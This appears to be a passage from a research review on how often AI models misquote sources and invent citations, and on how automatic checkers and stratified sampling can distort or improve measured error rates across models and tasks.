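The BBC published an earlier study of the same four assistants in February 2025. As Nieman Lab reports, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website and had its journalists review the answers. The journalists found that 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or absent from the cited article. According to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers and dates.

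The larger study, from October 2025, found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations. Its appendix gives the number of answers with lesser problems.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problem | Lesser problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
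| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| All | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

(The journalists were unsure about the remaining answers.)

Counting lesser problems, 40% of the answers with quotations had at least one faulty quotation. Some of these lesser problems may come from translation. Eighteen of the 22 broadcasters worked in languages other than English, and a quotation translated from an English source can't match the original word for word.

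The 13% and 12% figures have different denominators. The first is a share of quotations, while the second is a share of answers, each of which may contain several quotations. If every answer had two quotations that failed independently, a rate of 12% per answer would correspond to about 6% per quotation. The 13% also includes every alteration, while the 12% includes only significant problems. The two figures therefore can't show whether quotations became more reliable.

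The second study compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds on other measures. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison used 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. The first round included paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

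Quotations are probably more error-prone, relative to other claims, than the percentages per answer suggest. In the study, 17% of all answers had a significant factual inaccuracy, and 12% of those with quotations had a significant problem with a quotation, but an answer usually contains far more factual claims than quotations. If a typical answer had 20 factual claims and two quotations, all failing independently, the error rates would be about 0.9% per factual claim and 6% per quotation, almost seven times as high. The study didn't count claims or quotations, so the true ratio is unknown.

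It also gives no totals for invented, altered and misattributed quotations, but its examples show how they differ. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity included three faulty quotations. Two weren't in the cited articles and appear to be made up. The third reworded a real statement by a union leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Perplexity kept the correct figure of £8,000, so a checker who searched the article for that number would have found it and might have accepted the quotation.

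An altered quotation can originate in news coverage rather than with the model. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several media outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. An evaluator at Radio-Canada thought the mistake probably came from these reports. A checker who relied on them could have wrongly confirmed the quotation.

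Of the 128 significant problems with quotations, 87 (68%) were in answers that cited the evaluating broadcaster's content. The prompts asked for that content, and journalists can check their own articles more easily than someone else's, so the high share doesn't mean that assistants misquote broadcasters more than other sources.

The study could also miss direct quotations without quotation marks, because an answer containing one would not necessarily be among the 1,053. The US broadcaster NPR noticed that Perplexity didn't always distinguish a source's exact words from a paraphrase.

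The study does not appear to have been repeated in 2026. DW, the German international broadcaster, said that the EBU and its members were seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU still cited the October 2025 figures when it called for regulation of AI companies in July 2026. When the tests were run, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as the default before the study was published.

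### Court filings

Court filings contain some of the best-known invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, lawyers filed a brief in New York in 2023 citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, with false quotations and more false citations. The judge fined them $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with hallucinated material. Some filings cite invented authorities, some attribute false quotations to real judgments, and others misrepresent real judgments. The cases show that all three errors occur even in documents that lawyers have signed.

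The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which a model's citations were correct. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with a model's help in one year and 10,000 in the next, and 1% contain an invented case each year. The number of faulty briefs rises from 10 to 100, although the error rate hasn't changed.

The proportions of different error types in such a database are also unreliable. An opposing lawyer can find an invented case with one search, but has to read a real judgment to find that a filing misrepresents it. Invented cases therefore probably make up a larger share of the database than of all citation errors in court filings.

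### How much depends on search

A model with search can copy a publication's title, authors and identifiers, which a model without search has to recall. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that checking citations against authoritative databases consistently reduces both fabricated references and wrong details.

But search alone doesn't determine the error rate. Without search, fabrication varied almost tenfold between models in the biomedical study. All four assistants in the broadcasters' study could search the web, but the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 15% to 72% between them. Among answers with quotations, 4% to 20% had significant problems with the quotations. Rates also varied for a single assistant. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers overall but in 47% of those it gave to the BBC. In the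 BBC's tests, Copilot's rate fell from 27% to 10% between December 2024 and mid-2025.

Error rates for both citations and quotations therefore vary between systems, so a checker can't apply one system's rate to another. The biomedical study covered only systems without search and the broadcasters' study only systems with it, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of search. A researcher could measure that effect by giving the same models the same requests with and without search, then scoring separately whether each cited source exists, whether its details are correct and whether it supports the claim.

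The most useful check probably depends on whether the model could search. If it could not, a checker can start by confirming that each source exists, which takes little time and would have flagged about a third of the responses from the 2026 models in the biomedical study. More of the sources are likely to be real when the model could search, so the checker will have to spend more of the time reading them.

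## How the checking method shapes the measured pattern

People and programs that check claims sometimes reject true claims and accept false ones. These mistakes can cancel out in an overall score but still distort comparisons between groups of claims. A checker that is wrong more often about late claims, obscure subjects or numbers can create a pattern that isn't in the text, or hide one that is.

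Min and colleagues found this problem when they compared automatic checkers with their human labels. One checker, a small Llama model that read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, estimated PerplexityAI's factual precision at 71.6%, almost the same as the human figure of 71.5%. But it estimated ChatGPT's at 75.4%, against a human figure of 58.3%, so it ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

### A late rise that does not exist

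The error rate that a checker reports for a group of claims depends on the true error rate e, the share s of false claims that the checker catches, and the share f of true claims that it wrongly rejects.

measured error rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose that 10% of the claims are false in both halves of a text. The checker catches every false claim, but it also rejects 5% of the true claims in the first half and 15% in the second, perhaps because the later details are harder to look up. It then reports

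first half: 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%

second half: 10% + 90% × 15% = 23.5%.

The measured error rate rises by nine points, although the text is equally accurate throughout. If both halves have the same number of claims, this checker judges 91% of all claims correctly, so a checker with high overall accuracy can still produce a false pattern.

Researchers can correct for known checker errors by solving the formula for e, which gives e = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f). This works only if they know f for each half.

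| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured error rate | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Corrected with the average f of 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Corrected with each half's own f | 10% | 10% |

Correcting the figures with the average f makes the second half appear to have three times as many errors as the first, a bigger distortion than in the uncorrected figures.

A checker can also hide a real rise in the error rate. For example, a text might have a true error rate of 10% in its first half and 20% in its second. A checker that rejects no true claims, but catches 90% of false claims in the first half and only 45% in the second, would report 9% for both halves.

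A checker that wrongly rejects the same share of true claims in every group also distorts the comparison. If the true error rates are 5% and 10%, and the checker catches every false claim but also rejects 10% of true claims in both groups, it reports error rates of 14.5% and 19%. The second group's rate then appears to be about 1.3 times the first's, when it is actually twice as high.

### Missing evidence and missing names

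Obscure subjects have short reference pages. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about both a famous person and an obscure one, and an encyclopedia contains 95% of the true details about the famous person but only 60% of those about the obscure one. If a claim counts as correct only when the encyclopedia supports it, the model's measured precision is 76% for the famous person and 48% for the obscure one, a gap due entirely to the encyclopedia's coverage.

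Searching more widely helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) tested language models, with and without retrieved documents, on 1,337 claims from 92 machine-written articles. The systems could verify nearly 70% of the claims. They misjudged or did not assess the rest, most noticeably rare claims with little evidence.

A checker can also look on the wrong page. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but the evidence is on the film's Wikipedia page, so a program that reads only Flaherty's page rejects it. Biographies often move from the person to their films, employers and prizes, and if they do so late in the text, this mistake will be more common there.

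Splitting a text into claims can remove the names that a checker needs. For example, a checker cannot verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it is. This problem probably gets worse later in a text, where pronouns and phrases such as "the film" are more common. Some programs therefore rewrite each claim to make it complete, but inserting the wrong name would turn a true claim into a false one.

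### Claims that drop out of the count

Checkers also differ in how they treat a true claim that elaborates on a false one. For example, a model may invent a television role and then correctly describe the series. Suppose the second half of a biography has 20 claims, of which two are false and three are true elaborations on the false ones.

| Treatment of the three elaborations | Measured error rate |
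|---|---|
| Judge each one separately | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Label them irrelevant and count them as failures | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Label them irrelevant and leave them out | 2 ÷ 17 = 12% |

How a checker treats irrelevant claims affects the results for late claims most. Min and colleagues' score counts irrelevant claims as failures, whereas SAFE filters them out. Zhao and colleagues left this filter out of their checker because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' responses, and because earlier research had found that the filter removed relevant claims.

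Some claims go unscored because the checker can't judge them. In the financial benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the scoring program left unscored 36.8% of Claude's numerical claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT's, mostly because the cited document contained no number that the program could use as a reference. It scored 79% of Claude's claims about deferred pay but only 47% of those about shareholdings. If the unscored claims differ in accuracy from the scored ones, the comparison between deferred-pay and shareholding claims is biased.

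A filter for vague claims, like the one Vazhentsev and colleagues used, can bias a comparison between positions in the same way. They point out that claims late in a long text may differ in kind from early ones.

### Three automatic checkers on the same claims

To compare checkers, Zhao and colleagues collected 786 claims from 18 biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Three university students with full internet access judged each claim, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. All three students agreed on 685 claims (87%).

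| Checker | Agreement with the students | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE's automatic method | 69.97% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| Zhao and colleagues' own | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues attribute FACTSCORE's low agreement mainly to its use of a single Wikipedia page. The disagreement is partly a difference in standards, because FACTSCORE checks claims against a chosen source, while the students accepted evidence from anywhere. Min and colleagues, also using Wikipedia as the standard, had found that the best versions of their method came within two points of the human score for each system. But a score can be that close even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the mistakes cancel out.

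SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, then runs five Google searches. It reads only the short extracts in the results, which can lead to wrong verdicts. For example, it rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, because the extracts mentioned "75 wins & 50 nominations" and it treated all 50 as Academy Award nominations. Binding errors like this one by the checker could make numerical claims look less reliable than they are.

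Zhao and colleagues' checker first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, the checker rewrites it and runs one Google search. The search lets the checker accept true claims that Wikipedia lacks, but claims accepted in the first step aren't checked again, so any false ones stay accepted.

Even the best of the three disagreed with the students on 84 of the 786 claims. The comparison gives one agreement figure for the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether the disagreements were mostly false rejections or were more common late in the text. This matters because the case for facts exhaustion rests on differences in precision of two to three points. If the checker rejected three percentage points more of the true claims in texts on one topic than in texts on two, that could produce the whole effect. Such a gap is possible because longer treatment of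 one topic probably brings in finer details that are harder to find, although the web search should reduce the gap.

### Scoring mistakes in the financial benchmark

Zhu and colleagues' scoring program initially passed 70.8% of Claude's claims on the binding check, and it passed 93.8% after they corrected it. Claude's answers and the reference answers did not change, so the scoring correction alone lowered the apparent rate of binding errors from 29.2% to 6.2%.

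Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of the program's rejections and found that 172 were caused by errors in the program. These errors were of 18 kinds, such as mishandling periods described in free text and treating a refusal as a missing answer. After the corrections, program errors caused only two of 78 rejections in a new sample. Because Zhu and colleagues used Claude's answers to make the corrections, the program may still handle Claude's answers better than those of the other two agents.

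A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims, with equal numbers of fully accepted and rejected claims from each agent. For binding, the analyst disagreed with about 20% of the program's rejections and 5% of its acceptances. Because the program accepted about 91% of all claims, its false acceptances amount to about 4.4% of all claims. By the analyst's labels, 12% of claims had a binding error, so the program missed more than a third of these errors. It wrongly rejected only about 2% of the correct claims.

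The program's mistakes also depended on the kind of claim. Zhu and colleagues report separate counts for questions about a group's total shareholding, the hardest kind. Subtracting these from the whole-sample counts gives the row for all other questions.

| Kind of claim | Accepted, but wrong according to the analyst | Rejected, but right according to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals | 11 of 14 | 1 of 59 |
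| All others | 10 of 211 | 24 of 76 |

The program was too lenient with group totals and often too strict with other claims, so it probably understated the gap between them. These fractions aren't estimates for all claims, because the sample was chosen to include many rejections and had only 14 accepted group totals. The analyst also saw verdicts from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some labels.

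Checker error distorted the mix of error types even more. The program rejected 31 of the sampled claims because their digits or arithmetic didn't match the source, but the analyst judged 26 of these to be correct. When the sample is weighted to represent all scored claims, the ratio of binding errors to wrong values is about 4 to 1 under the program's verdicts and about 40 to 1 under the analyst's labels. The second ratio is very uncertain because wrong values were rare, but it strengthens the finding that these agents misassign numbers far more often than they miscopy them.

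### Checker accuracy by type, rarity and position

A checker that marks rounded numbers as false can make numerical claims look more error-prone than claims about people or places, which can't fail in this way. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two language models judged claims that another program had written from statistical tables. The program was allowed to round numbers so that the claims would sound natural. Most of the claims that one judge, Qwen3, marked false differed from the table only by minor rounding. The other judge, Llama 3.3, often made the same mistake until the researchers changed its instructions.

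However, claims with numbers aren't always harder to check. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge from memory 61,514 claims from public debate that professional fact-checkers had rated. For GPT-3.5, the presence of a number had no significant effect by itself, but the claim's wording and topic did.

| Group of claims | Share that GPT-3.5 misjudged |
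|---|---|
| Stated as fact | 41.2% |
| Expressed as opinion | 21.3% |
| Economy and environment | 37.1% |
| Health and pandemics | 21.9% |

All five models were less accurate on claims stated as fact. The most accurate, GPT-4o, gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its 73% accuracy covers only the other 57%. These are older models that were given no evidence, and the claims didn't come from long model-written texts. The rates therefore don't apply to a current checker with search, but gaps of 15 to 20 points show how uneven a checker's accuracy can be.

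Vazhentsev and colleagues tested programs that check claims using a language model's internal signals, without consulting any documents, and divided the claims into five groups by the popularity of their subjects. Two programs that rely on the probability the model assigns to a claim's words failed on the rarest subjects, possibly because an unfamiliar name lowers that probability even when the claim is true. A survey that used such a program could not separate the model's errors on rare subjects from the checker's.

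Evidence on position is more limited. Tu and colleagues' automatic checker found the same decline over the course of the hand-checked biographies as the annotators did, so the decline did not come from the checker alone. But the annotators also relied on Wikipedia, so both methods could show a decline that is partly false.

### Human labels from every group

The main safeguard is to have people label a sample of claims from every group that a study compares, such as early and late claims or claims about rare and familiar subjects. Each sample should include claims that the checking program accepted and claims that it rejected, weighted by how common each is, to reveal both kinds of checker error. The labelers should see the full text but not the program's verdicts, and they need sources beyond the one that the program used.

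*GauntletScore* (2026) follows part of this advice. It tests a checker that gives the parts of each claim to several independent readers, and it reports accuracy separately for supported and unsupported claims. It also releases the verdict on every claim, so other researchers could sort the claims by type and calculate both accuracy rates for each.

Measuring small differences in false-rejection rates requires many labelled claims. In the example with rates of 5% and 15%, checking 100 true claims from each half would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points for the difference. Reducing the margin of error to two points either way would require roughly 1,700 true claims from each half, and more if many of them came from the same texts. Zhao and colleagues' entire labelled set has 786 claims.

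## Whether the patterns are stable enough to define strata

A checker could use published error patterns to decide which claims to check first and to estimate the error rate more precisely from the same number of checks. Both uses assume that a pattern found in one model's biographies or financial reports also holds for other models, kinds of text and subject areas.

### Three grades of stability

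Suppose one model gets 10% of its early claims and 20% of its late ones wrong, while another gets 11% and 12% wrong. Both are less accurate later in the text, but checking the second model's late claims first gains almost nothing. It therefore helps to grade stability by how much of a pattern carries over from one model to another.

| Grade | What stays the same | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
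| Direction | One group has a higher error rate than another | Check that group first |
| Ranking | Several groups come in the same order | Work through the groups in that order |
| Size | The largest gap between groups is less than twice the smallest | Decide in advance how many claims to check in each group |

The factor of two is arbitrary, but most of the differences between studies are much larger.

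### Grades for the published patterns

The next table applies these grades to six patterns. The ranking columns compare fifths of a text, levels of rarity, kinds of number and parts of a reference. "Unknown" means no study makes a suitable comparison.

| Pattern | Models: direction | Models: ranking | Models: size | Domains: direction | Domains: ranking | Domains: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
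| Later claims are less accurate | mostly | no | no | mostly | partly | partly |
| Claims about rarer subjects are less accurate | yes, without search | partly | no | mostly | unknown | no |
| Numbers are less accurate than other claims | unknown | partly | unknown | no | unknown | no |
| Dates are less accurate than other claims | unknown | unknown | unknown | perhaps | unknown | unknown |
| Citations have more problems than other claims | no | partly | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |
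| Quotations have more problems than other claims | probably | unknown | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Most models become less accurate as a text goes on, but by very different amounts. In long summaries by the four models that Yang and colleagues tested, the average gap in faithfulness between the last fifth and the rest ranged from 0.7 points for Mistral to 8.4 for GPT-4o mini. The first fifth was the most faithful for GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but the second was for Llama.

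Llama's pattern was steadier across subject areas. Averaged over eight article lengths, the last fifth of its summaries scored 5.4 points below the rest for government reports, 6.0 for research preprints, 8.2 for medical papers and 8.3 for Wikipedia articles. The last fifth had the lowest average in all four areas, and the first fifth had the second lowest in three and nearly tied for it in the fourth. The pattern may not extend to tasks other than summarizing, because short answers that the same model wrote from memory showed no late rise in errors.

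Rarity has the most consistent direction. Models without search did worse on rarer subjects in every comparison, although refusals and missing evidence account for some of the drop. The size of the drop varies widely. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision differed by 64 points between the most and least frequently mentioned people, while in encyclopedia articles by three newer models, the gap between two sets of subjects was 8 to 15 points. The ranking grade is "partly" because different measures of rarity put the same subjects in different groups.

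Numbers seem to be riskier than other claims in some texts but not in others. They had the highest error rate of any word class in ChatGPT's biographies, by a small margin, but GPT-4o answered short questions about quantities more accurately than questions about people. The ranking of different kinds of number was partly consistent across the three agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. All three were least accurate on totals for a group of investment firms. Claude and GPT were next least accurate on a manager's three largest holdings, but DeepSeek was less accurate on how deferred-pay plans are funded than on those holdings, although the program scored only 17 of DeepSeek's claims about plan funding.

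The evidence on dates comes mainly from GPT-4o's short answers and from chatbot conversations sorted by topic, so the grade for dates is no better than "perhaps". Several audits, including the one of cardiology answers, can't be used in the table because they sorted only the errors.

For citations, even the direction of the difference varies between assistants. Among the four news assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini had more answers with significant sourcing problems than with factual inaccuracies, while Copilot and Perplexity had slightly fewer. Within a reference, titles tend to be the most accurate part and identifiers the least. Quotations are probably riskier than other claims in news answers, but the share of answers with a seriously faulty quotation varied fivefold between assistants.

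### How far apart the error rates must be

A pattern with a consistent direction is of little use for defining strata if the groups' error rates barely differ. One way to measure the difference is by how much stratifying by these groups would improve an estimate of the overall error rate.

Suppose a checker estimates that rate from a random sample of claims. The variance of the estimate measures how much it would change from one sample to the next. With proportional sampling, each stratum's share of the checks equals its share of the claims, so a fifth of the text gets a fifth of the checks. If stratum h contains a share W of the claims and has an error rate p_h, and the overall error rate is p, then

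reduction in variance = sum over strata of W × (p_h − p)² ÷ (p × (1 − p)).

The sum measures the variation between groups, and p × (1 − p) is the total variation among claims that are either right or wrong. The reduction is zero if every group has the error rate p, and 100% if some groups are entirely right and the others entirely wrong.

For position, the main text of Yang and colleagues' paper gives five scores for Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of 5,000-token articles: 0.73, 0.72, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.60. Treated as shares of correct claims, these average scores imply error rates of 27%, 28%, 28%, 32% and 40%, with an average of 31%. The reduction is then

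(0.04² + 0.03² + 0.03² + 0.01² + 0.09²) ÷ 5 ÷ (0.31 × 0.69) = 0.0023 ÷ 0.214 = 1.1%.

A stratified sample of 1,000 claims would be about as precise as a random sample of 1,011. The last fifth has a lift of 40 ÷ 31, or about 1.3. The appendix gives different scores for Llama, but they lead to a similar result, with a reduction of 0.8% and a lift of 1.2.

Rarity can do much more. Take two equally large groups of claims with the precision that Min and colleagues found for the most and least frequently mentioned people, 80% and 16%. The overall error rate is 52%, and the reduction is

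0.32² ÷ (0.52 × 0.48) = 41%.

Here 100 stratified checks would give about the same precision as 170 random ones. This is close to the largest gain that stratifying by rarity could produce, because the calculation leaves out everyone between the extremes. With five equal groups spaced evenly from 80% to 16%, the variance would fall by about 21%.

However, these groups consist of whole biographies, and the rarity of the subject is the same for every claim in a biography. A checker with one long text would instead have to use the rarity of the people, films or places that each claim mentions. The formula also assumes that the checker samples claims independently. Claims from the same text tend to be right or wrong together, so 30 claims from one biography provide less information than one claim from each of 30 biographies.

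In the financial benchmark, the 11% of questions that involved group totals produced 44% of the binding errors, a lift of about 4. The lift is higher when measured against claims, because these questions produced only 310 of the 4,369 claims the program scored. The table gives this claim-based lift for each agent, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' counts.

| Agent | Group totals with a binding error | Other numbers with a binding error | Lift of group totals | Reduction in variance |
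|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 2.7% | 8.3 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 1.7% | 11.0 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57% | 11.3% | 3.8 | 12% |
| All three | 55% | 5.5% | 6.2 | 20% |

The agents got similar shares of the group totals wrong, but the lift for GPT is almost three times the lift for DeepSeek because DeepSeek made far more errors in the other numbers. A lift published for one model can therefore be wrong for another even when the risky group has the same error rate in both. All these figures are based on only nine groups of firms.

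### One weak point in six models

A newer benchmark tests more models on the same groups of judgments. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models decided insurance claims in 3,780 invented case files covering auto, property and health insurance. For each case, a model made three intermediate judgments:

- eligibility, which is whether the contract and the claimant meet the requirements for a claim;
- event and causation, which covers what happened and what caused the loss;
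- coverage, which is whether the policy covers the loss or excludes it.

The model also decided whether the insurer should pay. The first figure in each table cell is the share of judgments that were wrong, and the figure in parentheses is the share of those cases in which the payout decision was also wrong.

| Model | Eligibility | Event and causation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% (63%) | 27% (42%) | 8% (59%) |
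| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% (51%) | 24% (42%) | 8% (49%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21% (41%) | 30% (29%) | 16% (43%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 17% (49%) | 27% (39%) | 13% (54%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19% (34%) | 29% (28%) | 12% (53%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11% (36%) | 29% (42%) | 16% (71%) |

The event and causation part had the highest error rate for every model, between 24% and 30%. Of the other two parts, coverage was less accurate than eligibility for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5-27B, and more accurate for the other four models. The lift for event and causation ranged from 1.3 for DeepSeek to 1.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, again because the models differed more on the easier judgments than on the hardest.

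Agreement between models weakened when the groups were smaller. The benchmark also has the models judge individual rules, and the rule with the most errors varied by model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B, it was whether an expense falls under a contract exclusion. DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-Flash both made the most errors on a second rule, which each misjudged about 76% of the time, and Kimi made the most on a third.

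The pattern was similar when claims were split by type of insurance. All six models made their least accurate payout decisions on medical claims, but Gemini was more accurate on property claims than auto claims (84% against 76%), while Kimi was more accurate on auto claims than property claims (87% against 78%).

The difficulty of each category for humans would have been a poor guide to the weak point, event and causation. Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers, and they were most accurate on event and causation, at 97.6%, compared with 95.1% on coverage and 93.5% on eligibility.

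The weak point may arise partly because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files. Switching to files written by a DeepSeek model changed the accuracy of payout decisions by at most 1.1 points, but that comparison doesn't cover the three intermediate judgments. The benchmark also collects each judgment in a separate request, so it can't show whether a long report on the same claim would have the same weak point.

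### Frequent errors and consequential errors

A group with many errors may not contain the errors that matter most. In five of the six models, a mistake about event and causation was less likely to accompany a wrong payout decision than a mistake about either of the other parts. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-27B, eligibility mistakes were the least likely to accompany one.

Frequency can still outweigh this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged event and causation in 1,006 cases, and 42% of these, or about 425, also had a wrong payout decision, compared with about 176 for eligibility and 186 for coverage. If all three judgments take equally long to check, someone looking for wrong payouts would do best to start with event and causation. The same holds for every model except DeepSeek, for which event and causation is practically tied with eligibility. To choose between groups, a checker needs to multiply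 the error rate by the share of errors that come with a wrong payout decision, because either rate alone can mislead.

The models made the payout decision without seeing their earlier judgments, so intermediate mistakes and wrong payouts probably occur together because some cases are harder. These figures do not show that the intermediate mistakes caused the wrong payouts.

Many smaller errors had no visible effect. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged at least one rule in 63% of the cases, but it still made the right payout decision in about three quarters of those. An error rate counts each of these mistakes the same as one that denies a valid claim.

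### A pattern that depends on the question

A pattern can hold across models but fail when the prompt changes. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six image-reading models 856 chest X-rays, with three prompts for each X-ray, producing 15,408 outputs. A program compared the findings mentioned in each output with labels taken from radiologists' reports, and counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations.

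Longer outputs were more likely to contain a hallucination. Wang and Li measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen output with a hallucination is longer than a randomly chosen output without one. A value of 0.5 means length gives no information. The AUC was 0.782 for all outputs together and between 0.712 and 0.908 for individual models, but it varied by prompt.

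| Prompt | Faulty outputs, range across models | AUC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all findings | 79% to 97% | 0.645 |
| Give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes) | 79% to 99% | 0.789 |
| Is there evidence of a particular finding? | 21% to 65% | 0.449 |

Length did not help predict which answers to the yes-or-no question were faulty. The AUC for all outputs together is inflated because the diagnoses were long and nearly always faulty, while the yes-or-no answers were short and more often right. Much of what length predicts may be which prompt the model received. Long outputs also have more chances to be counted as faulty, since a single error is enough. Length can help a checker choose between outputs, but it doesn't identify the risky claims inside one.

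The kind of X-ray affected error rates in opposite ways for different models. Gemini 3 Flash's outputs were faulty for 89% of normal X-rays, compared with 67% to 69% of X-rays with one or more findings. BiomedCLIP, which matches an image to a list of findings instead of writing freely, failed on 8% of normal X-rays and 66% to 81% of the others. If a checker used Wang and Li's four groups of images as strata, the variance would fall by about 29% for BiomedCLIP, 24% for Qwen2-VL and 3% for Gemini, and hardly at all for LLaVA-NeXT.

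Rarity also had a different effect here than in biographies. The models most often invented common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and most often missed rare ones, such as fractures, which they overlooked in 75% of cases. Checking only the statements in a report would reveal the inventions but not the omissions. The results don't show that a statement about a common finding is more likely to be false than one about a rare finding, because common findings are also more often present.

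Wang and Li also measured whether the models failed on the same images and prompts. They used the phi coefficient, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide exactly. It averaged 0.46 over the 15 pairs of models and ranged from 0.11 for Gemini and Qwen2-VL to 0.82 for Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT.

The yes-or-no questions suggest one reason for this range. The right answer was "yes" for 79% of them. Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT usually answered "yes" and were wrong on about 21%, nearly the same as the share of questions whose right answer was "no". Qwen2-VL usually answered "no" and was wrong on 65%. By Wang and Li's accuracy figures, questions about findings that weren't in the image account for nearly all of LLaVA-NeXT's errors on this prompt but only about 4% of Qwen2-VL's. Treating those questions as a stratum would therefore work very well for LLaVA-NeXT but be useless for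 Qwen2-VL.

### Risky groups learned on one model and tested on another

The most direct test of stability is to identify the risky groups from one model's errors and count how many of another model's errors fall into them. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) did this with five small and medium-sized open models in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*. They collected 50 to 500 outputs per model and task, and used a checking program, such as a compiler, to find the faulty ones. Another language model then wrote simple rules, called filters, to recognize the faults.

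| Task | Faulty outputs caught by the model's own filters | Caught by another model's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Code in MLIR, a language for building compilers | 69% | 24% |
| Descriptions of molecules | 57% | 14% |
| Summaries that must not reveal private data | 83% | 68% |

The filters for summaries transferred well because the models made the same simple mistake of naming people, in phrases such as "approved by John". The code filters were more specific. One caught a nonexistent command that a Qwen model often used, so it is of little use for a model that makes up different commands.

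A filter made for one model can also reject good outputs from another. One filter for the smallest Qwen model rejects code that starts with blank space, because such outputs from that model are almost always empty. Another model might start good code the same way.

These are faults in form, which a program can detect with certainty, and patterns in false claims may carry over between models differently. Still, the results agree with those for the insurance judgments, where the models shared a broad weak point but did not all do worst on the same rule. Broad groups seem to carry over better than narrow ones, but they also tend to mix true and false claims, which makes them less useful as strata.

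Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example of this mixing. They took a program that estimates the probability that an answer is right and corrected its estimates for each topic. For computer-security answers with an estimated probability of 70% to 80%, the result looked accurate, since 74.7% were right. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the others. Splitting these answers this way would reduce the variance by about 21%, far more than dividing a summary into fifths.

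Fedorova and colleagues also fitted corrections on one set of questions and applied them to others. Corrections based on topic transferred less well than those based on the model's reasoning, and sometimes made the estimates worse than no correction. The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on short questions rather than long texts. A checker who has only the finished report can't see the reasoning, although hedged wording might serve as a rough substitute.

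### Published strata or a pilot sample

A checker could take both the groups and their error rates from published studies, or check a small pilot sample to re-estimate the rates for each model and task.

The first option takes no extra work, and it prevents the checker from inventing groups to fit a handful of early errors. But the rates may be wrong for the model being checked. Suppose a study reports error rates of 30% and 10% for two equally large groups, and a checker with time for 100 claims takes 90 from the first group. The table shows what happens if the pattern holds and if it is reversed. The estimate gives both groups equal weight, regardless of how many claims are checked in each. The standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the true error rate.

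| Plan | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 checks, pattern holds | 28 | 5.3 points |
| 90 and 10 checks, pattern reversed | 12 | 7.4 points |
| 50 checks in each group, either way | 20 | 3.9 points |
| 100 checks at random, either way | 20 | 4.0 points |

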